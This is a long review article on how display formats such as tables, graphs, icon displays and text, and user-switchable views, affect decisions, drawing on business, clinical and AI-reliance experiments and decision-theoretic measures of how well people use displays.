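# How Display Format and User-Switchable Views Affect Human Use of Decision-Support Outputs

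## What display format means and how its effect on decisions is measured

A decision-support output is information that a person receives to help them make a choice, such as a sales report, a weather forecast, a summary of drug trials, or a computer model's diagnosis with a confidence score. Its display format is the form the information takes, such as a table, a graph, written text or an icon display (a picture in which each symbol stands for one person or case). Since the 1980s, researchers in accounting, psychology, medicine and computer science have run experiments to learn which format helps with which task, and whether people decide better when they can pick or switch the format themselves. Both questions now also apply to overseers, whose job is to check an AI system's output and accept, correct or stop it.

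### One data set in three formats

Suppose a company counts the complaints that its two branches receive each quarter. Here are the counts as a table:

| Branch | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| South | 12 | 11 | 10 | 8 |

The same counts as a bar graph, with one block per complaint:

```
North  Q1  ████
       Q2  ██████
       Q3  █████████
       Q4  █████████████

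South  Q1  ████████████
       Q2  ███████████
       Q3  ██████████
       Q4  ████████
```

And as a sentence: North received 4, 6, 9 and 13 complaints in the four quarters, and South received 12, 11, 10 and 8.

A manager who needs South's third-quarter figure will find it fastest in the table, by looking up one row and one column. In the graph, the manager has to count blocks. The graph shows the trend much better. North's bars grow by more each quarter while South's shrink, and most people will see this before they read a label. The sentence works over the phone, though its eight numbers already strain a listener's memory. A writer could shorten it to "North overtook South in the fourth quarter", which gives one conclusion immediately but leaves out everything else.

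The table, the graph and the long sentence are informationally equivalent, meaning that a reader can work out from any one of them everything the others show. The short sentence is not equivalent to them, because a reader can't recover the eight counts from it. Simon's *On the Forms of Mental Representation* distinguishes informational equivalence from computational equivalence, which holds only if reaching the same conclusions also takes about the same amount of work. His example is a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, with one line cutting it into two squares and another running from corner to corner. To find out whether the two lines meet inside the rectangle, a person could prove it from the axioms of geometry, solve a pair of equations for the coordinates, or draw the figure and look. All three methods start from the same information but take different amounts of effort.

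To find where the extra effort comes from, Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, split the use of a display into search (finding the relevant items), recognition (seeing that the items match something one knows how to use) and inference (drawing the conclusion). One of their test cases was a school physics problem that asks for the ratio of two weights in a system of ropes and three pulleys. The solution takes seven short steps in either format. When the problem was written as a list of statements, their model of a solver had to check items 138 times, because the facts needed for a single step were scattered through the list. When the items were indexed by their place in a diagram, the next fact was nearly always adjacent to the current one, so almost no search was needed. Format also affects recognition, since a peak or a smooth curve is obvious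 on a graph but hard to spot in a table of coordinates. They argued that inference depends much less on format.

The figure of 138 comes from a model that reads down a list in a fixed order, so it explains why formats differ in effort but does not measure how much better real people do with one format than another. Larkin and Simon also say that a diagram helps only people who have learned how to reason from it, which they use to explain why physics students so often "refuse to draw diagrams". An advantage measured among trained readers may therefore not appear among untrained ones.

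Equivalence lets experimenters isolate the effect of form, because if people perform differently with two displays that carry the same information, the form must be responsible. *Flexibility in data interpretation* (2013) reports two experiments in which participants looked at made-up study results, such as taste ratings of soft drinks by flavour and age group, and judged whether each variable had an effect and whether the two interacted. Participants worked more efficiently with line graphs than with tables, but their performance with graphs varied more from one question to another. They also detected a variable's effect more easily when the variable appeared in the graph's legend than when it ran along the horizontal axis. The complaints graph has a similar bias. Its bars are grouped by branch, so each branch's trend is easy to see, but comparing the branches quarter by quarter requires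 looking back and forth across the graph. Grouping the bars by quarter would reverse that. Because such details matter, "graphs beat tables" is too coarse a claim to test, and much of the research instead looks for cognitive fit, a match between the form of a display and the kind of mental work the task needs.

### Who controls the format

Experiments also differ in how much control users have over the display. With a fixed format, the designer or experimenter chooses for them. With a user-selected format, the user chooses once, before starting the task. With a user-switchable view, the user can change formats during the task, such as from a graph to a table and back. With free manipulation, the user can also filter the data or drill down from a total to the items behind it.

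Switching a view changes how the data are represented, unlike filtering, which selects the data to show. *Toward a Deeper Understanding of the Role of Interaction in Information Visualization* (Yi, Kang and colleagues, 2007) sorts 311 interaction techniques from papers and working systems by what the user wants to achieve. It puts asking for a different representation ("encode"), asking for more or less detail, and filtering in separate categories. Commercial tools tend to bundle these functions. *Making sense of complex data using interactive data visualization* (Janvrin, Raschke and Dilla, 2014) contrasts static displays, where the preparer chooses the content and form, with interactive ones, where users choose which data to see, how to see them, or both. Under this definition, finding that managers did better with an interactive dashboard does not by itself show which kind of choice helped.

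Results for one kind of user control don't carry over to the others. When experimenters assign formats at random, they learn how a format works for people in general, including those who would never have picked it. When people pick for themselves, those who choose graphs may simply be better at reading graphs, so comparing them with people who choose tables mixes the effect of the format with differences between the people. The fair test compares a group that had a choice with a group that had none. Switching lets a user take the trend from the graph and the exact figure from the table, which no single format allows, but the user has to notice that a switch would help and spend time on it. With filtering, two users of the same system may see different data, so informational equivalence holds for what the system could show them but perhaps not for what they saw.

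### What researchers measure

Most of the experiments use some of the following measures.

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often answers are right, or how close an estimate comes to the true value |
| Time | How long the person takes |
| Confidence | How sure the person (or the model) is |
| Calibration | Agreement between confidence and how often the person or model is right; answers held with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time |
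| Preference | Which format the person likes best or would choose |
| Appropriate reliance | Accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong |
| Over-reliance | Following wrong advice |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting right advice |

These measures can disagree. The disagreement that matters most in practice is the preference-performance gap, where people like one format best but make better decisions with another. Where this gap exists, an organisation that chooses its displays by user survey will pick the format people prefer over the one they decide best with. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, note that most studies of uncertainty displays rely on perceptual accuracy or on self-reports such as satisfaction and confidence. They warn that these measures may have an unclear or even opposite relationship to good use of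 the information.

How accurately people read a display can also be a misleading measure of how well they decide with it. *Evaluating Visualization Decision-Making with Cognitive Models*, by Bancilhon, Padilla and Ottley, discusses a bar chart of one-year survival for an 80-year-old man with prostate cancer, which shows 100% with surgery and 96% with conservative treatment. Bars make small differences easy to see, so a patient could read this chart perfectly and still give the difference of four percentage points more weight than it deserves. The paper also describes an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which participants managed a fantasy sports team. They estimated how often a new player would raise the team's score, then decided whether to pay for that player. The designs that produced the least biased estimates did not produce the best decisions.

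When a display contains advice, researchers often ask people how much they trust it. Their answers measure an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway, or may trust it only because it agrees with them. They reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found three competing views of the concept and no agreed set of metrics. Two studies that both report "better reliance" may therefore have measured different things.

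The results also depend on which formats each participant sees. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one format, and researchers compare the groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant uses every format, and researchers compare each person's results across formats. This cancels out differences between people and lets participants say which format they prefer after using them all, but what they learn with one format can affect how they use the next. Some studies mix the two designs. Kale and colleagues gave each participant one of four chart types and showed it both with and without the average marked.

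### A yardstick in points

Suppose a new display raises the average score in an experiment by three points. Whether that is a large improvement depends on how many points the display could have added for someone who used it perfectly. Decision theory gives a way to calculate that number.

Take an AI system that is right in 80 of 100 cases. A person can accept or reject each answer. Accepting a right answer earns 1 point, accepting a wrong one costs 2, and rejecting earns 0. Someone who accepts everything without looking earns 80 − 40 = 40 points, and someone who rejects everything earns nothing. So 40 is the best score available without further information. Now a display labels each case by the system's confidence:

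| Label | Cases | Right | Wrong | Points if the person accepts them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 70 | 63 | 7 | 63 − 14 = 49 |
| Low confidence | 30 | 17 | 13 | 17 − 26 = −9 |

The best use of the labels is to accept the "high" cases and reject the "low" ones, for 49 points. The display can therefore add at most 9. A reader who earns 43 has gained 3 of those 9, or a third of the possible benefit:

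(43 − 40) / (49 − 40) = 1/3

Wu and colleagues call the 40 the rational baseline, the 49 the rational benchmark and the difference the value of information. A reader who scores below 40 would have done better to ignore the display and accept everything, but that score alone can't establish whether the reader learned anything from the display. The gain from a display also depends on what the person already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats the joint value of the AI's signal and the person's own as the relevant quantity for an assisted person. Someone who could already tell the easy cases from the hard ones would gain fewer than 9 points from these labels.

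The example also shows a weakness in the usual way of counting reliance. A person who accepts everything handles 80 cases "appropriately", since 80 answers are right. A person who makes the best use of the labels accepts 63 right answers and rejects 13 wrong ones, for a total of 76, but earns 9 points more. The count ranks them the wrong way round because it gives every error the same weight. It also includes bad luck as error. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example of carrying an umbrella when the forecast justifies it, which isn't a mistake even if the day turns out dry. By the same reasoning, a person who accepts the seven wrong answers in the "high" group is not at fault.

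*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the lost points by cause. It defines the level of reliance as how often a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from their own. It then separates the points lost by relying on the AI too much or too little overall from those lost by relying on it in the wrong cases. In the example, suppose one reader accepts all 70 "high" cases and 20 of the "low" ones, and earns 43 points on average. Perhaps this reader thinks a 57% chance of being right is good enough, when at these stakes accepting is worthwhile only if the chance is above two in three. Another reader accepts 70 cases, which is the right number, but includes 6 "low" ones and leaves out 6 "high" ones, and also averages 43. A clearer display might well help the second reader, who mixes up the cases, but the first has read the labels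 correctly and needs to be told how many points a wrong acceptance loses.

Calculating how well a perfect reader would do with each display can also show when two formats differ in how much information they contain. Wu and colleagues imagine a person who decides each night whether to salt a car park. Salting on a night that stays above freezing loses 10 points and failing to salt on a freezing night loses 100, so salting is worthwhile once the chance of frost passes one in eleven, or about 9%. The expected low is always 5°C, but the uncertainty around it varies from night to night, so the chance of frost ranges from under 1% to about 16%. A display of the expected temperature alone is worthless here because even a perfect reader averages −7.96 points, the same as with no forecast. With a display that includes the uncertainty, a perfect reader averages −5.69. If real participants did better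 with the second display, the extra information could explain the whole difference, and the experiment would provide little evidence about graphic design. Wu and colleagues also calculate that, at a dollar per decision plus a cent per point, careful reading would raise participants' expected pay by only about 2.5%, which gives them little incentive to look closely.

A study can measure how well people make decisions only if it gives them enough information to work out the best decision. Hullman and colleagues checked 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in human judgment, and found that only 10 gave participants that information in at least one condition. In the other 29, some of the apparent errors may come from participants making different guesses about the goal.

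Another question is whose payoffs should count. Most people offered a choice between $450 for certain and a coin flip for $1,000 take the $450, although the coin flip is worth $500 on average. Bancilhon and colleagues doubt that a display should push people out of such a preference, and suggest that an ideal one might help them decide by their own reference points. This objection is strong for a patient weighing up an operation, but weaker for an overseer who accepts or rejects answers on an employer's behalf, because the employer can set the penalty for each kind of error in advance.

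## Tables against graphs in business decisions, and the theory of cognitive fit

By the early 1980s, computers could turn a manager's page of figures into a chart, and many researchers assumed that charts would make trends clearer and so improve decisions. Their experiments gave this idea little support. *An Investigation of the "Tables Versus Graphs" Controversy in a Learning Environment* (DeSanctis and Jarvenpaa, 1985) cites a 1984 survey by DeSanctis that covered seven studies of decision quality. One found graphs better, three found tables better and three found no difference.

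### The early experiments

Lucas (1981), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Use of Computer-Based Graphics in Decision Making*, asked middle and upper managers on an executive course to play an importer who orders stock each quarter before knowing demand. They received the probability distribution of demand and could test order quantities in up to eight simulations with past data before placing orders for a year. Some used a terminal that printed on paper, and others saw one of five types of display on a screen. The results provided only limited support for graphics, and the managers' decision styles also seemed to affect how well they did.

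*An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of Graphical and Tabular Data Presentations* (Remus, 1984) compared tables and graphs on a production scheduling problem, in which the aim is to meet changing demand at the lowest total cost. The two formats led to equally costly decisions. But when Remus reduced the erratic part of people's decisions, tables did better. Perhaps people with tables followed better rules but applied them too inconsistently for the benefit to show in their costs. Remus returned to the problem in 1987 with data that varied either a little or a moderate amount. According to *The Joint Effects of Interactions between Data Display and Task Variables* (Wilson, Addo and colleagues, 1994), people did better with tables when the data varied little and with graphs when it varied more.

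Dickson, DeSanctis and McBride (1986), in *Understanding the effectiveness of computer graphics for decision support*, ran three experiments with a total of 840 business students and got different results in each. In the first, students interpreted the data equally accurately and made equally good decisions with bar charts and with tables, although they rated the tables as easier to read. In the second, students with line plots did better than those with tables. The third tested how well a report conveyed a message, and graphs helped only when the report held a vast amount of information and the reader needed a fairly simple impression of it. Any one of these experiments alone would have led to the wrong general conclusion, and the team warned that findings from "one shot" studies might be artefacts of their particular situation.

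Averaging across studies doesn't solve this problem. Montazemi and Wang (1988), in *The Effects of Modes of Information Presentation on Decision-Making*, reviewed 24 studies and pooled the results of 16. They found that bar charts were slightly better than tables on the precision of the information. But if graphs help with some tasks and hurt with others, a small average difference mostly reflects which tasks the researchers chose.

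### Vessey's theory of cognitive fit

In 1991 Iris Vessey, an information systems researcher, proposed that experiments comparing tables and graphs had produced conflicting results because they used different kinds of task. Vessey's theory of cognitive fit divides tasks into symbolic and spatial. A symbolic task requires precise values, such as last quarter's sales in one region. A spatial task requires seeing how values relate, such as whether sales are rising faster in one region than in another. The theory also classifies tables as symbolic, because they present separate numbers, and graphs as spatial, because they show the relations between numbers as heights, distances and slopes.

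To solve a problem, a person forms a mental representation of what they know and what they need to find out. Both the display and the task shape this representation. Speier, Vessey and Valacich (2003), in *The Effects of Interruptions, Task Complexity, and Information Presentation*, explain that people use tables mainly through analytical processes, such as calculation, and graphs through perceptual ones, such as comparing heights by eye. When the display and the task call for the same kind of process, people can use it both to read the display and to solve the problem. When they differ, people have to translate, for example by turning the height of a bar back into a number before adding it to another. Translation takes effort and can introduce errors, so the theory predicts that people will be slower, less accurate or both.

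Wilson and colleagues tested the theory with four questions about quantities over twelve periods. One of their tables contained these numbers:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 4,759 | 932 | 3,975 | 2,881 | 1,370 | 1,290 | 171 | 3,629 | 989 | 698 | 2,737 | 3,300 |

Here is how a person could answer each question from this table or from a bar graph of the same numbers:

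| Question | With the table | With the bar graph |
|---|---|---|
| Simple symbolic: what is the quantity in period 2? | Look up 932 | Find the second bar, follow its top across to the axis and estimate a number |
| Complex symbolic: what do periods 1 and 7 add up to? | Look up 4,759 and 171 and add them to get 4,930 | Estimate two numbers from the axis and add them |
| Simple spatial: which is larger, period 1 or period 2? | Look up two numbers and compare them | See which bar is taller |
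| Complex spatial: which of periods 1, 3, 4 and 7 is nearest the midpoint between the highest and lowest? | Work out the midpoint of 4,759 and 171, which is 2,465, then find that period 4 is 416 away and period 3 is 1,510 away | Imagine a line halfway between the tops of the tallest and shortest bars and see which bar ends closest to it |

The theory is most convincing for the midpoint question. Answering it from the table takes a sum, a division and two subtractions, but most people could answer it from the graph without thinking of any numbers.

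### Testing the theory on simple questions

Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, tested the theory on 128 MBA students, who answered questions about an account's deposits and withdrawals over a year. The students' response times followed the predicted pattern, but their accuracy followed it only partly, because they were more accurate with tables even on the spatial questions. Vessey and Galletta thought these questions might have been too simple for a graph to help.

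A year later, an experiment by Coll gave the opposite result on questions of this kind. Wilson and colleagues report that Coll's participants were more accurate with tables when retrieving specific values and with graphs when retrieving relative information, as the theory predicts. Neither result looks like chance, since the reported probabilities were below 1 in 2,000 for Vessey and Galletta and below 1 in 10,000 for Coll.

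Wilson and colleagues suspected that the two experiments had used questions of different complexity. They had a way to judge this, which Addo had developed earlier for questions about graphs. It estimates how much time a question adds in three ways:

complexity = time for the steps + time to isolate the relevant items + time for the wording

The steps are identifying an item, scanning, comparing and estimating, which is the hardest. Items that are far apart take longer to isolate, so comparing periods 1 and 8 is harder than comparing periods 1 and 2. The wording of a question also matters, because "which is shorter?" can take longer to answer than "which is longer?", although Addo found only partial support for this. Wilson and colleagues phrased all their questions positively and varied only the steps and distances.

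Thirty-six business students answered all four questions in both formats. An answer to a symbolic question counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true number.

| Question | Correct with table | Correct with graph | Seconds with table | Seconds with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbolic | 100% | 75% | 6.0 | 10.2 |
| Complex symbolic | 86% | 86% | 24.6 | 20.7 |
| Simple spatial | 97% | 100% | 6.8 | 6.5 |
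| Complex spatial | 58% | 58% | 36.6 | 25.9 |

The table was clearly better for looking up one number, and students answered the midpoint question almost 11 seconds faster with the graph. The format hardly mattered for deciding which of two periods was larger. Wilson and colleagues took the times as support for the theory, because graphs had a larger advantage on spatial questions than on symbolic ones. The addition question doesn't fit the theory well. It is symbolic, so the table should have been better, but on average the students answered it four seconds faster with the graph and were right just as often. Averaged over both symbolic questions, tables were faster by only about a sixth of a second.

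The 5% margin may be part of the reason. For the numbers above, it allows a graph reader an error of up to 47 units in estimating the quantity in period 2, but up to 247 in estimating the sum of periods 1 and 7. Rough readings are good enough for the sum, and rough numbers are easier to add in one's head than exact ones. The experiment also had only one question of each type, so the apparent effect of complexity might come from some other feature of the question.

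Complexity mattered more than the theory had allowed for. The combination of format and complexity accounted for 32% of the variation in answer times, and the combination of format and question type for 16%, so it is plausible that Vessey and Galletta had asked easier spatial questions than Coll. But those two experiments had differed in their accuracy results, and Wilson and colleagues found no reliable effect of either combination on accuracy. Their students were about equally accurate with tables and graphs on both spatial questions. Wilson and colleagues therefore had to infer effects on accuracy from effects on time. They suggest that the students kept to a fixed standard of accuracy and took as long as they needed to reach it, so a deadline or a reward for speed might have turned the differences in time into differences in accuracy.

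### Translating the data or changing the method

According to the theory, people whose display doesn't match the task spend effort translating the information. They could also avoid that effort by solving the problem in a different way. Jarvenpaa (1989), in *The Effect of Task Demands and Graphical Format on Information Processing Strategies*, asked people to make choices with different graphs and recorded how they acquired and evaluated the information. The results suggested that a format changes the mental effort and benefits of each method of deciding, and that people choose their method accordingly.

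A graph can change a decision even when it is read correctly, because it can change how the reader compares the options. Suppose a buyer has to choose among four suppliers on price, quality and delivery time. The buyer could consider everything about one supplier before moving to the next, or compare all four on price, drop the expensive ones and compare the rest on quality. A graph that puts the four prices side by side makes the second method easy, so the buyer may use it even if the first would lead to a better choice.

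The two accounts overlap, since Vessey and Galletta define fit in terms of costs and benefits. But they lead to different expectations when display and task don't match. People should be slower if they translate between them, but if they switch to an easier method, they may be at least as fast as anyone else and make worse decisions.

Dennis and Carte (1998), in *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making*, found the second pattern when they compared maps with tables for geographic tasks. People with maps were faster and more accurate when the task depended on which areas bordered each other, but faster and less accurate when it didn't. Few people made the effort to turn what they saw on the map back into precise numbers. *Fitting Graphical DSS to Task Characteristics* reports two experiments with similar results. In the first, a decision support system that displayed tables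 suited a simpler task, and one that displayed graphs suited a complex task in which people had to understand the relationships among many pieces of data. The second experiment, on how people reached their decisions, showed that those with graphs tended to use less of the information. This is efficient if what they leave out is irrelevant, but measuring only speed would make it look like a benefit in every case.

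For a long time hardly anyone measured cognitive effort, although it is the central link in the theory. In *Task-Representation Fit's Impact on Cognitive Effort in the Context of Decision Timeliness* (Bačić and Henry, 2018), 68 participants, nearly all undergraduates, solved simple and complex accounting problems with tables or graphs and rated their effort on a seven-point scale. On the simple problems, using a format that matched the task made no significant difference to effort. On the complex ones, it lowered the ratings by a little over a third of a point. For example, participants rated the effort of a complex spatial problem at 5.55 with a table and 5.19 with a graph. People who reported more effort took longer but were not less accurate.

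These results support the theory's account of time more than its account of accuracy. Part of the reason is the effort scale, which includes statements such as "I thought very hard about which answer to pick". A person may agree with this because the display was awkward or because they were being careful. Being careful should improve answers, which could cancel out the harm from an awkward display. Bačić and Henry also point out that people who accept a rougher answer to save effort will report little effort and make more mistakes, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

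### Interruptions

Vessey later extended the theory to complex tasks. A person can add two numbers from a table, but as a symbolic task grows more complex, they eventually can't keep up with the calculations and start to judge by eye. A graph should then become the better display, even though the task still calls for exact numbers. Speier and colleagues call this the crossover point and expected it to happen sooner with interruptions, because an interrupted person has less attention to spare.

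In the experiment, 136 undergraduates on a production management course were randomly given either tables or graphs, and half of them were interrupted. During each task, four messages appeared on the interrupted students' screens saying that their manager wanted something done immediately. In the complex symbolic task, students ranked possible sites for a facility by cost, which involved up to 30 pieces of information and 18 calculations. A score of 100% meant the best possible answer.

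| Complex symbolic task | Table | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Without interruptions | 83% | 68% |
| With interruptions | 68% | 73% |

Interruptions eliminated a 15-point advantage for tables. Interrupted students with tables also found the amount of information more overwhelming than any other group did. Speier and colleagues conclude that graphs support interrupted people better than tables on such problems, but their data show only that tables lost their advantage, since elsewhere they describe the 68% and 73% as comparable.

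On the complex spatial task, a version of the production scheduling problem that Remus had used, students with graphs scored higher than students with tables, as the theory predicts (60% against 50% without interruptions, and 48% against 40% with them). The results on the simple symbolic task fit the theory less well. Students with tables were slightly more accurate (75% against 72% without interruptions) but took longer (176 seconds against 155). Speier and colleagues had predicted that tables would be faster, and reported that their test supported this. However, the test checked only whether interruptions changed the difference between the formats, so it could support the prediction even though graphs were faster.

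The results of Wilson and colleagues also fit poorly with the crossover idea. Their students were faster with a graph, and no less accurate, even when adding just two numbers. Speier and colleagues, however, found a large advantage for tables in a task with up to 18 calculations when participants were not interrupted. If complexity alone decided when graphs overtake tables, the harder task should have favoured graphs more. The precision each task required may matter as much as its complexity. A graph is good enough for a sum that can be off by 5%, but ranking sites by cost may depend on small differences between totals.

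### Practice

The early experiments may also have been unfair to graphs because business students and managers were used to tables. DeSanctis and Jarvenpaa tested this by giving people time to learn. They had 75 MBA students study 16 periods of financial results for each of five made-up companies and forecast earnings per share for the next three years. One group had spreadsheets, another had bar charts with rounded, consistent scales, and a third had bar charts with awkward scales that changed from chart to chart. After each company, the students could compare their forecasts with the accurate figures.

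| Average forecast error | First company | Fifth company |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| Graphs with consistent scales | 19.6% | 9.3% |
| Graphs with awkward scales | 24.4% | 16.0% |

The groups did about equally well on the first four companies. On the fifth, students with well-scaled graphs were significantly more accurate than both other groups. DeSanctis and Jarvenpaa concluded that graphs can help once people have practised with them, and that single-trial experiments would not show this benefit.

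The evidence for this conclusion is weak. In the most direct test, the groups' rates of improvement did not differ significantly. DeSanctis and Jarvenpaa give several reasons why that test might have missed an effect, including missing answers that reduced the number of students in the analysis. But with comparisons on five separate occasions, the chance that at least one would look as good as theirs by luck is roughly one in ten. Their graphs were also closer to a graph and a table in one, because the exact dollar value was printed at the end of each bar and students did not have to estimate any numbers.

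Liberatore, Titus and Dixon (1988), in *The Effects of Display Formats on Information Systems Design*, did not find the same benefit in a field experiment with engineering managers at the aircraft maker Lockheed-Georgia. The managers interpreted the displays more accurately over time, but graphs showed no advantage over tables. Practice can clearly make people better at reading business displays, but it is still uncertain whether practice helps more with graphs than with tables.

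### What people preferred

In several of these experiments people favoured tables, whether or not they did better with them. The students in Dickson and colleagues' experiment found tables easier to read than bar charts but made equally good decisions with both. In the forecasting experiment, the students with tables were more confident after the first company than those with graphs, but no more accurate. By the fifth company they were no longer more confident, and the students with well-scaled graphs were forecasting better. The Lockheed managers had no clear preference until the end, when they favoured tables for financial reports.

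Vessey and Galletta's students also preferred tables, and they preferred symbolic problems to spatial ones, but many understood that certain displays suit certain tasks. Vessey and Galletta concluded that giving managers the displays they want would do little to improve their performance, and that designers should study the tasks instead. The students' preferred format was the right one for exact lookups, but preference and performance diverge when people keep using tables for tasks that a graph would make easier.

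People may have liked tables out of habit. Eberhard (2021), in *The effects of visualization on judgment and decision-making*, reviewed 133 articles published since 1990, eight of which reported effects on people's confidence in their decisions. Visual displays raised confidence in six and lowered it in two. In one of the six, by Tang and colleagues, graphs made people more confident about financial decisions than tables did, but no more accurate. So people can be more confident than their performance justifies with either format.

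### How far the theory predicts

Researchers developed the theory of cognitive fit to explain experiments that had already been done, so its success in explaining them is weak evidence for it. Its best prediction is that people who need one exact number do at least as well with a table as with a graph, and later research reviewed in *Flexibility in data interpretation* supports this. According to the same review, graphs usually help when people must see relationships among several numbers, although one study by Meyer found the opposite.

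Support for the theory is less consistent for more complex decisions. Bačić and Henry count more than 50 papers that use the theory, and find that those on complex tasks give it mostly partial or even contradictory support. Part of the difficulty is that "graph" covers many kinds of display. *Presentation of Multiattribute Data* (Umanath and Vessey, 1991) reports an experiment in which people had to consider many attributes at once. When the amount of information increased, they did best with schematic faces, in which each feature of a cartoon face stands for one attribute, and did no better with graphs than with tables. Classifying both graphs and faces as "spatial" would not have predicted this. More recent work compares types of graph. For example, *Are all pictures worth 1,000 words?* (Granitto, 2025) compares bar graphs with line graphs for showing changes over time. Researchers have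 also applied the idea of fit to non-numerical questions, such as whether to present an argument as a diagram or as text.

Eberhard's review shows that results still vary widely by field. Most of the psychology studies found that visual displays made judgments more accurate, and eight of the nine that measured response time found faster responses. Of ten studies in financial reporting, only one found a gain in accuracy, three found no gain, and six found that accuracy fell, mainly because they tested graphs with distorted scales or other misleading features. These counts include comparisons between different graphs, so they don't settle whether graphs work better than tables. Students made up the sample in 69% of the 182 experiments in the review, so it is unclear how well the results apply to experienced managers.

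A more basic problem is that the theory can't be used to choose a display until someone has classified the task, and researchers don't always agree on the classification. Christiaens, Wets and Vanthienen (1998), in *Developing a Decision Support System Using the Cognitive Fit Approach*, tried to apply the theory at a chemical company. They interviewed the managers of its quality-control laboratories, identified about 15 types of decision and tried to sort them into symbolic and spatial ones. They classed comparing two values as symbolic and assigned it a table, whereas Wilson and colleagues had classed the question of which of two periods is larger as spatial, which calls for a graph. The choice of format made almost no difference to that question in Wilson and colleagues' data, but if both labels are allowed, the theory can explain better results with either format.

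How a task is classified can also depend on what the user wants from the data. One laboratory manager needed to review the analysts' work, and the obvious display was a table of how many analyses each person had done. The interview showed that the manager wanted only a quick overview, not exact numbers, so Christiaens and colleagues reclassified the task as spatial and chose a graph. They concluded that someone who knew this much about a decision could have picked the right display by common sense, without the theory.

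## Clinicians given the same data as icons, charts, tables or written text

Most participants in the business experiments were students. Medical researchers have run similar comparisons with working doctors and nurses, on problems close to those they face every day.

### One clinical trial in four displays

A clinical trial has planned checkpoints at which statisticians test whether one treatment is doing better. Between checkpoints, the doctors in charge look over the results without running statistical tests, because frequent testing makes a false positive more likely. But if one treatment looks far better, they can stop the trial for an unplanned analysis, since it would usually be unethical to keep giving patients the worse one.

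*Influence of data display formats on physician investigators' decisions* (Elting, Martin and colleagues, 1999) tested whether display format affects the choice to stop a clinical trial for an analysis or enrol more patients. At a cancer centre in Texas, 34 physicians who ran clinical trials made this choice for four hypothetical trials, one shown as a table, one as a stacked bar graph, one as a pie chart and one as an icon display. The researchers told them that the trials were unrelated, but built all four displays from the same data and varied only which treatment was ahead.

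The better treatment worked for 88% of patients and the other for 62%. One group had 50 patients and the other 60. If the 50 had the better treatment, a simplified icon display would look like this, with a filled square for each patient whose treatment failed:

```
Better treatment      Other treatment
□□□□□□□□□□            □□□□□□□□□□
□□□□□□□□□□            □□□□□□□□□□
□□□□□□□□□□            □□□□□□□□□□
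□□□□□□□□□□            □□□□□□□■■■
□□□□■■■■■■            ■■■■■■■■■■
                      ■■■■■■■■■■
```

If the treatments were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 500 trials. Elting and colleagues therefore counted "stop" as the correct decision every time.

| Display | Correct decisions | Average time | Doctors who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icons | 82% | 37 seconds | 0 |
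| Table | 68% | 35 seconds | 21 |
| Pie chart | 56% | 36 seconds | 5 |
| Bar graph | 56% | 34 seconds | 8 |

The paper's abstract reports that 43% of doctors were right with the bar graph, but its results section reports 56%, which is almost certainly the correct figure. No whole number of doctors out of 34 comes to 43%. The paper also reports accuracy by academic rank, and the totals by rank and by display match only if 19 doctors (56%) were right with the bar graph.

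None of the doctors remarked that the data looked alike, and six said the data were so different that comparing the displays was meaningless. When they saw the data as icons, eleven commented on how large the difference between the treatments was.

Doctors were right significantly more often with the icons than with the pie chart or the bar graph, but not significantly more often than with the table. The reported test result implies that nine doctors were right with the icons but not the table, and four the reverse. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that icons are better than tables, the usual way to show medical data.

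### Better judgment or more stopping

Since "stop" was always correct, the percentage of correct decisions is simply the percentage of doctors who stopped. A display that made everyone stop, whatever the data, would have scored 100%. To find out whether icons improve judgment, an experiment would also need trials in which the treatments hardly differ and the doctors should carry on. Suppose it gave these results, where the first column comes from the real experiment and the second is invented:

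| Display | Stopped when the difference was large | Stopped when the difference was trivial | Correct overall, with equal numbers of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icons | 82% | 60% | 61% |
| Table | 68% | 20% | 74% |

Elting and colleagues acknowledge that icons might make people overreact to unimportant differences, and that their experiment could not examine this. If icons do have this effect, the table would be the better display.

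Some evidence suggests that pictures of people can push viewers towards action. Stone (2003) describes an experiment in which people said how much they would pay for a toothpaste that halved the number of users who developed gum disease, from 30 to 15. They would pay more when these numbers were shown as stick figures than as numerals. Later experiments found similar effects with asterisks and bar graphs, so the human shape was not essential. Elting and colleagues' bar graphs had no such effect, perhaps because they showed successes as well as failures. But their icon display also showed both, so this can't be the whole explanation.

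Clinicians can also judge one treatment to be better when the difference is not statistically significant. *Presenting comparative study PRO results to clinicians and researchers* reports a test of this, using displays of how patients in a trial rated their own health. For some questions, the correct answer was that two treatments were "about the same", because the p value on the display showed that the difference was not statistically significant. Only 20% of clinicians with pie charts and 17% of those with bar graphs answered correctly. The most common answer was the treatment with the better raw figures. A display that makes differences look bigger would probably make this mistake more common, although choosing the better treatment is not the same as deciding to stop a trial.

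Also, the doctors who wanted more data were not necessarily wrong. Elting and colleagues concede that a careful investigator might never act on a single look at a trial, and might reasonably want stronger evidence than a difference of 26 percentage points. The doctors had to judge whether the difference was large enough to stop the trial, without being told how to weigh an unneeded analysis against leaving patients on the worse treatment. By the standard that Hullman and colleagues applied to studies of AI-assisted decisions, the doctors did not have enough information to work out the best choice.

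The experiment does show that the display can change what experienced doctors decide. Wyatt (1999) argued for this more modest conclusion in *Same information, different decisions*, an editorial in the same issue of the *BMJ*, which held that the format of clinical information matters as well as its content.

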